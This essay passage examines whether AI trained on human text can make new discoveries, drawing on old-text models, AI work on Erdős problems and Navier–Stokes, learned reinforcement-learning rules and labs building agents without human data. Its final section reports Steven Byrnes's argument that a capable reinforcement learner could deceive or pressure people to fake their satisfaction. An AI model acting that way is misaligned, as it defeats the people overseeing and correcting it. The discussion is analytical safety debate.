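| Retrieval | Found an answer that someone had already published |
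| Recombination | Put known facts or methods together in a way nobody had written down, but that a specialist could have managed without much trouble |
| New result by known methods | Settled a question that specialists had tried and failed to settle, mainly with techniques they already had |
| New method | Invented a technique that specialists lacked and can use on other problems |
| New concept | Changed the terms in which people state the problems, as relativity did with time |

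Strassen's way of multiplying matrices counts as a new method because it works inside much larger calculations. A new result is hard to distinguish from a recombination of known ideas, since the difference depends on how hard specialists had already tried to solve the problem.

### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have now trained models that someone could use for the relativity experiment. Michael Hla built GPT-1900 for this purpose. According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, he used old books and newspapers and filtered out references to Einstein, relativity and quantum mechanics. *GPT-1905* describes a companion model whose training text runs almost to Einstein's first paper on relativity and includes Lorentz's theory of the electron, one of Einstein's starting points. The training text for TypewriterLM, described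 in *Pretraining Language Models on Historical Text* (2026), ends a little later. The largest such model is probably talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | Before 1900 | 3.3 billion | About 22 billion tokens |
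| GPT-1905 | Before 1905 | 3.3 billion | About 40 billion |
| TypewriterLM | Before 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion |
| talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

The main danger is leakage, where later text slips into the training data through a wrong date, a modern introduction or a footnote. Models memorise readily, so one trained on a few stray pages about relativity could appear to have discovered it. Levine and colleagues filtered their documents with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but talkie can still describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. The training data for the standard version of GPT-1900 also includes some later text, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a stricter version. The developers of Ranke-4B, a model from the History LLMs project,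 drop documents of doubtful date, and if a document has several possible dates, they use the latest.

Modern influences can also reach a model after pretraining. To teach talkie to hold a conversation, Levine and colleagues wrote its first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period. But they then used one Claude model to grade its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After reinforcement learning, an earlier version of talkie spoke in lists, like a modern website.

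The published tests of talkie so far set a much more modest task than discovering relativity. One measured how well the model predicted the text of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Its predictions got worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Leaked text about Roosevelt and the war may partly explain why it predicted events of the 1930s and 1940s better than later ones. In any case, the test is about predicting events, and a physicist who could not have foreseen the Second World War might still have discovered relativity.

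In the other test, which bears more directly on the question, Levine and colleagues showed their old-text models some programs in Python, a language created decades after the cutoff, and gave them 100 attempts at each of a set of programming problems. The models did far worse than models trained on the web, though the larger old-text models did slightly better than the smaller ones. Every correct program was either a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The researchers think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. On the scale above, it is a very simple case of recombination.

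Failure in such tests proves little about larger models. By the usual rule of thumb, talkie's pretraining took about 2 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/300 of the number used for the larger Llama 3 model. Its training text is also full of scanning errors. In a controlled comparison, models trained on raw machine scans of old books performed 30 per cent as well as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books, and 70 per cent as well after simple cleaning of the scans. A model with the same design and amount of computation as talkie, but trained on web text, did better on average, though the two were similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic.

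Levine and colleagues repeat a question asked by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: could a model trained on text up to 1911 discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915? They do not report testing this. They estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. A model of that capability would make the test fairer.

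Relativity is also a slightly awkward example for Silver and Sutton, who stress experiments. Einstein ran none for special relativity. The measurements that troubled physicists were already published, so a model trained on them would have had much the same evidence. But it would have had no way to check whether it had succeeded, because nobody in 1905 could have written an evaluator for relativity like the ones FunSearch and AlphaEvolve rely on.

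### Erdős problems, solved and already solved

Current models can also be tested on questions that nobody has answered. Paul Erdős left many hundreds of them, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom objected that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed.

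This was retrieval, but it was useful because relevant papers can be scattered and can use different words for the same thing. The mathematician Terence Tao considers such time-saving work the most immediate benefit of AI in mathematics. The episode also shows how easily people can overrate a result, since a correct proof looks much the same whether a model found it in the literature or worked it out itself.

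The next well-known claim held up much better. In May 2026, OpenAI published a model's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites it as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. The 18-page argument relied on a deep theorem that was already known, so it was at least a new result by known methods. It may also have introduced a new method, since it has already inspired further work according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, though OpenAI is not a neutral judge of its own model's work.

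The ten advances in that title came from GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, and included answers to two more Erdős problems. OpenAI supplied proofs in Lean, the language AlphaProof also uses. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted in August that none of the ten had been peer reviewed. Even with a valid Lean proof, a mathematician has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters. Lean also can't show whether a method is new, or even whether a proof is a translation of a published one.

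OpenAI chose which of these successes to announce, and outsiders could not tell how many problems it had tried. Epoch AI, a research institute, therefore set up an independent test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how Bloom chose 68 interesting and difficult problems from the 652 still open on his site in August 2026. He wanted problems whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

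Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and more attempts, Astra solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000.

| Problem | Astra's answer | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
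| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 |

Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. More attempts might still have solved some of them, because a problem that Astra can solve one time in three has about a 30 per cent chance of remaining unsolved after three attempts. A newer model seems to have helped more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, many of them by a later OpenAI release.

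The models that Epoch AI tested are very unlikely to have retrieved their five solutions. Nobody knew of a solution to any of the problems in August, the models' training data ended no later than June, and they had no internet access. The five solutions are therefore new results, although the models could easily look up known methods in an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Epoch AI left it to mathematicians to judge whether any of the solutions is more than a new result.

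The low score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, since each proof also had to be written in Lean. Formalizing the 18-page unit-distance disproof took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because Lean's library lacked the deep theorem the disproof used.

### The Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can form a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. The official wording of the problem allows such a force.

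Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the main strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They build an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combine them into a flow with a singularity. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the sum of these forces may not be smooth. By 2023 they had produced a singularity this way for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, but their force was too rough to meet the prize's conditions. The remaining problem was to arrange the layers so that the total force stayed smooth.

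OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's system reached its proof. Groups of agents running on an unreleased model could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a singularity in the Euler equations with no outside force. The staff then moved agents from other problems, gave them the Euler proof, and had another program collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. About 10,000 agents in one group reached the final proof 88 hours after the effort began.

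This is the most impressive new result by known methods so far. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner, told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone expected this Millennium problem to be solved next. But the people who invented the strategy had been unable to complete the last step, so the proof may well contain a new method too. The Euler result is perhaps more likely to contain one, because the earlier singularity depended on an outside force and the Euler singularity does not.

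Mathematicians have had trouble telling whether the proof contains a new method. They accept it because Lean has verified it, but the paper is 166 pages long and very hard to read. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician who worked with AlphaEvolve, complained to NPR that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, and that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". James Maynard of Oxford also found it very difficult to get any understanding from it. A technique that nobody can extract and use elsewhere is not yet a new method by the scale's definition, although a good rewrite of the paper could change that.

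The origin of the ideas is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same questions with several AI models, including OpenAI's. They announced a singularity for the Euler equations with a smooth force twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It also acknowledges starting the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems.

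If Buckmaster and Alpöge's approach did reach the agents, the system deserves less credit, but it would still have had much left to do. According to Quanta Magazine, the pair had only an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. Even the rumour could have helped, because it made the problem look worth the money. Georgiev and colleagues saw a similar effect on a smaller scale when AlphaEvolve found better Nikodym sets after they told it that such sets existed.

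### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 groups of results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent of the problems, counting only results that OpenAI considered significant enough to publish. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

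Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release, because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It revised 14 more. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals.

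By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable. But he worries about those without Lean proofs, and thinks a few of the errors may be serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

Mathematicians disagree widely about the collection. Infobae quotes Michael Douglas of Harvard, who thinks it began a new era for mathematics and goes beyond even the Navier–Stokes proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the manuscripts were so badly written that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Hector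 Pasten, in Chile, thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Good citations help in grading novelty because they show which parts of an argument are old.

The results in the collection deserve different grades. Those with Lean proofs are probably mostly new, provided the formal statements are right and nobody finds an earlier proof, as happened in 2025. A few claims would deserve a higher grade if correct. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros whose real part is above 7/8. Mathematicians had not proved this for any fixed number below 1 despite more than a century of work, so a valid proof would very likely need a new method. Another manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.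 Nobody had independently confirmed either claim when the manuscripts came out.

Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of questions so specialised or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. Posing a good question is closer to forming a new concept than answering someone else's is, so if the mathematicians are right, this would count against the idea that human text confines a model to human questions. If the model posed its questions in terms that mathematicians already use, though, this would still be some way from forming new concepts like those of relativity.

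### Whether these tests would catch a new concept

None of these discoveries clearly introduced a new concept. Silver and Sutton could take that as support, but tests with open problems are poorly suited to finding new concepts. A list of open problems from 1904 might have included how fast the Earth moves through the ether, the substance that physicists thought carried light. Relativity would not have counted as an answer, because it did away with the question. Epoch AI's checker likewise accepts only a proof or disproof of the exact statement it was given. A proof can introduce new concepts, but the test gives no extra credit for them.

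People have to read an argument to notice such a concept, and use the concept before they can tell whether it is any good. Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) made the reading easier in *First Proof Second Batch*. They gave several AI systems ten problems from mathematicians' own research and published the human and AI solutions with referees' reports. Readers can compare the human and AI approaches to the same problem, which a Lean certificate does not allow.

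We can also learn little from these discoveries about how much pretraining on human text contributes. The Navier–Stokes agents combined pretraining and later training with a very large search. They exchanged 2.7 million messages, consulted the literature and worked under people who decided which problem to pursue. Nobody has repeated the effort with one of these parts removed.

One new theorem is enough to refute the ceiling claim that a system built on human text can only repeat or rearrange what people know, even if it's unclear which part of the system produced the theorem. But the case for pretraining depends on whether the human text helped, and showing that would require comparing the system with one trained without any.

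## Starting points that use no human data

No system built so far without human text could attempt a problem as hard as Navier–Stokes, so any comparison has to rely on smaller experiments. In some, a machine discovers its own learning rule. In others, a network trains on artificial languages before it trains on any English.

### Evolving a learning rule

In meta-learning, an inner loop trains agents, and an outer loop changes how agents learn based on how well the trained agents perform. The outer loop can pass on a way of learning without passing on knowledge, which is roughly how Patel described evolution.

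Suppose an agent consists of a single number, θ, and its reward is −(θ − 10)², so it does best when θ is 10. It starts at 0, where the slope of the reward is 20, and its learning rule is to add η times the slope to θ. If η is 0.1, one step takes the agent to 2 and its reward to −64. The outer loop then calculates how that reward would change if η were slightly larger. It would rise at a rate of 2 × (10 − 2) × 20 = 320 per unit of η, so the outer loop raises η. The next agent also starts at 0 but learns faster.

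DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind, is a far larger version (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*). Instead of the single number η, it has a neural network that defines what each agent should learn from its actions, rewards and predictions. The agents also make some predictions with no fixed meaning, so the search can discover what is worth predicting. The network began with random weights. A large population of agents used it to learn, each in its own environment, and the researchers repeatedly adjusted it in the direction that would have made the agents more successful.

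*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that one rule, Disco57, which was found using 57 Atari games, scored 13.86 on those games, higher than earlier rules that people had designed. The score is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play usually counts as 0 and a human tester as 1. Every agent in such a test starts with random weights, but the rule came from the same games, so the score is little evidence of how well the rule would work on other tasks.

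Better evidence comes from games that the search had not used. Disco57 also worked well on ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, and on 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. The researchers then added both sets to the search and produced a stronger rule, Disco103. Both rules also worked on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) described an earlier rule that was trained only on toy environments and had some success on Atari.

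Byrnes views evolution as a search over learning algorithms, and DiscoRL fits that view better than pretraining does. But the search covered only the learning rule. People still chose the agents' architecture and designed all 103 games and their rewards. The search also took a lot of compute. Gaspard (2026) notes in *GREMLIN* that finding Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU cores, and that Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps of play.

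### Random games

Gaspard, an independent researcher, tested whether randomly generated games could replace the human-designed ones. In each game the state is a list of 32 numbers, the player has four actions, and a neural network with random weights determines what each action does. Half the reward depends on following a randomly generated strategy, and the other half is another random network's score for the next state. Gaspard kept games where an ordinary learning algorithm beat fixed patterns of actions, and used 16 of them to train a learning rule.

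The trained rule beat its random starting point on all 26 games tested. Six of these were games that people had designed, including Breakout and a lunar-landing game. A standard algorithm called DQN did better on all six, and on all 16 training games. The trained rule was also unreliable. On Space Invaders, three of its five agents scored close to DQN's average of 297, but the other two scored 19 and 34, well below the untrained rule's average of 150.

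Random games can teach a network something about how to learn. They may be able to teach much more, because Gaspard had only one training run and about 1/150 as much experience as Disco57. But a person still chose the kind of randomness and which games to keep.

### What a learned rule leaves out

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested whether Disco103 helps an agent adapt when its surroundings change. The agent played a simple catching game, and Luo reversed its controls partway through. Disco103 and DQN, the method it was compared with, both train partly on stored experience. When Luo gave them stores of the same size, DQN led by 0.090 on a measure of performance after the switch. Disco103 had led by 0.516 when DQN's store was larger and still held a lot of experience from before the switch, so that lead came from how quickly old data disappeared rather than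 from a better learning rule.

Luo also used DeepSea, a game in which an agent must make a long series of correct moves to reach the main reward. At a depth of 12 moves, Disco103 solved the game in 12 of 15 runs, and DQN and another standard algorithm each solved it in 11. None was reliable at greater depths. At least in this game, the learned rule did little to solve the cold-start problem, which pretraining does help with.

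### Practising on artificial languages

Training on data generated by a program can give a network some idea of what to expect. In 2025, Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths did this for language in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives every possible language a probability, and revises these probabilities as it sees examples. McCoy and Griffiths used a prior that favours languages with short descriptions built from a few basic operations, such as repeating a pattern or nesting one pattern inside another.

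They generated many artificial languages from this prior. A copy of the network learned from a sample of each language, and the outer loop adjusted the starting weights so that later copies would learn better. The final network could learn a new artificial language from a few examples, much as a Bayesian learner can. It could also learn from millions of words of English, which would take the Bayesian program far too long. It predicted words in adults' speech to English-speaking children slightly better than an ordinary network of the same design.

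This is similar to Zador's view that evolution may supply some useful structure for language but no vocabulary. However, researchers chose the basic operations because they seemed relevant to human language, so the prior contains human knowledge even though its training data contains no human text. Sutton's bitter lesson is a warning against building in such knowledge.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, also from 2025, Michael Hu and colleagues used a simpler method, training language models on strings of matching brackets before any English. To continue such a string, a model has to track which brackets are still open, much as a reader has to remember a sentence's subject through a long interrupting clause. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed about a third fewer tokens of English to predict text as well as one trained only on English. The run used only about 1.6 billion tokens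 of English, roughly a ten-thousandth of Llama 3's training data, so the saving could be much smaller at full scale.

The artificial data doesn't have to resemble language. In a cellular automaton, a simple rule repeatedly updates each cell in a row or grid according to its neighbours. For *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024), David van Dijk's laboratory at Yale trained small language models to predict the patterns these rules produce. Models trained on complex patterns later did better at reasoning puzzles and at predicting chess moves than models trained on very repetitive ones. Highly chaotic patterns also tended to be less useful.

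These experiments show that some of what a model gains from human text is general structure, which it can also learn from other data. They do not provide a substitute for the rest, such as knowledge of what a contract is, which a model cannot learn by training on brackets.

### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver's company wants to do without human data on a much larger scale. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that it aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence". Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver* reports that Silver told WIRED human data is like a fossil fuel that provided an amazing shortcut, while systems that learn for themselves are like a renewable source. Patel used almost the same comparison to defend starting with human text.

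Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, describes Silver's plan as building agents that learn by acting in simulated worlds. In her summary, he objects that language models only recombine what people have written, though recent results in mathematics already count against that.

Investors put $1.1 billion into Ineffable Intelligence in April 2026, at a valuation of $5 billion. It was the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that four of the six people given the title of cofounder in September came from Google DeepMind. One is Junhyuk Oh, who worked on DiscoRL and will run reinforcement learning. Kahn takes Oh's hiring as a sign that the company will use AI to search for better learning algorithms.

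Silver also worked on AlphaStar with Oh and two of the others. AlphaStar is an awkward precedent for the plan because it played badly without human data. DiscoRL may have given Oh reason to think that better learning rules would change this, but its rule still struggles with long sequences of moves without reward and has not yet done so. The company had no product in September 2026, and it does not seem to have published any results.

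### Oak Lab and the big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed's company, Oak Lab, is based on the big world hypothesis, the claim that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. They told Sequoia Capital that this is partly because the world contains other agents. Two of the largest systems in existence could not fully model each other, because they would be equally complex. Every agent therefore has to rely on approximations. An approximation that suits an agent's present surroundings will be wrong elsewhere, so the agent must keep learning to adjust it.

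This is a strong argument against freezing a model's weights, but not against training it on human text. An accountant who changes employers has a lot to learn about the new firm but still uses nearly everything she knew before. How much an agent must learn on the job depends on how much its surroundings have in common with its earlier training, which is not specified in the hypothesis.

The hypothesis is a more direct objection to Silver's plan. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that any simulation is microscopic compared with the world and will leave out things like wear in a robot's motors. When the hosts brought up self-driving cars that had trained mainly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers must have kept finding and correcting mismatches between the simulation and real roads. He wants the agent to build its own simulator from experience and correct it when a prediction fails.

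Sutton said that no system yet learns a model of the world and then plans with it. MuZero does so in board games, which is probably why Javed added that no system does it with abstractions it discovered itself. Javed also expects Oak Lab's methods to do worse than current ones before they do better. If he is right, outsiders could learn little from poor early results about whether the approach works.

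Sutton proposes copying as the source of prior knowledge. Robots will be digital, so their makers could copy an experienced one and let it keep learning, instead of spending huge sums on retraining from the internet. A copy would inherit everything the earlier robot had learned, along with its bad habits and any loss of plasticity that a method like continual backpropagation had not prevented. Copying also leaves open whether the first robot should start from human text or learn from scratch.

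### Which starting point is safer

A developer can tell a language model in English not to break a promise, and the model already has a fairly good idea of what a promise is. Much of its reasoning is also in words, so people can check it for signs of trouble, although the words may leave out some of what determines the answer. An agent that learned from scratch might have no concept of a promise. Its designers would have to express what they wanted through rewards.

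Such an agent might be hard to understand. Javed gave the example of elite athletes, who have odd private terms for very specific things they do, and sometimes no term at all. An agent that forms its own abstractions might have millions of these. Silver and Sutton acknowledged in 2025 that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

AI systems that start without human data can still be interpretable. Thomas McGrath and colleagues showed in 2022 that many human chess concepts could be read from AlphaZero's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted chess concepts from it that seemed to be new to people, and four grandmasters got better at the relevant positions after studying examples. Oh and colleagues found that some of DiscoRL's predictions were about large rewards that would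 soon arrive. But interpreting an agent that learned in the open world would be much harder, because the rules of chess are completely known and players had spent centuries naming its concepts.

Steven Byrnes thinks the danger comes mainly from systems that use reinforcement learning, as he believes the brain does, and much less from language models. A language model copies human behaviour directly, so if its training text is full of people being considerate, it will tend to produce considerate text, whether or not that achieves anything. A reinforcement learner is considerate only if its reward makes it care about people, or for as long as being considerate helps it reach its goals. People care about each other partly because of innate social drives, and nobody knows how to write an equivalent reward function. Byrnes therefore expects a powerful agent of this kind to be ruthless by default.

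Silver and Sutton are more hopeful and suggest that a system could adapt its reward in response to people's reactions, so that signs of distress would lead to a correction before the harm became serious. Byrnes objects that a capable agent could learn to produce signs of satisfaction by deceiving or pressuring people. His objection seems right for an agent that understands people well, which is what Silver and Sutton hope to build.

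The contrast with language models is the weaker part of Byrnes's case, because developers now give these models a great deal of reinforcement learning too. DeepSeek found that R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, and that rewarding a later model for keeping to one language slightly reduced performance. Training for reward alone can therefore make reasoning less readable. Developers may have to work to keep a language model's reasoning and motives close to human ones, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's play, but competition gives them a reason not to.

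A pretrained model also begins with detailed knowledge of software, money and how to persuade people. If later training gives it bad motives, it can act on them immediately. An agent that learned only in simulated worlds would know none of this at first. Its developers would have some time to study it before it could deceive anyone, provided they kept it away from people and the internet.
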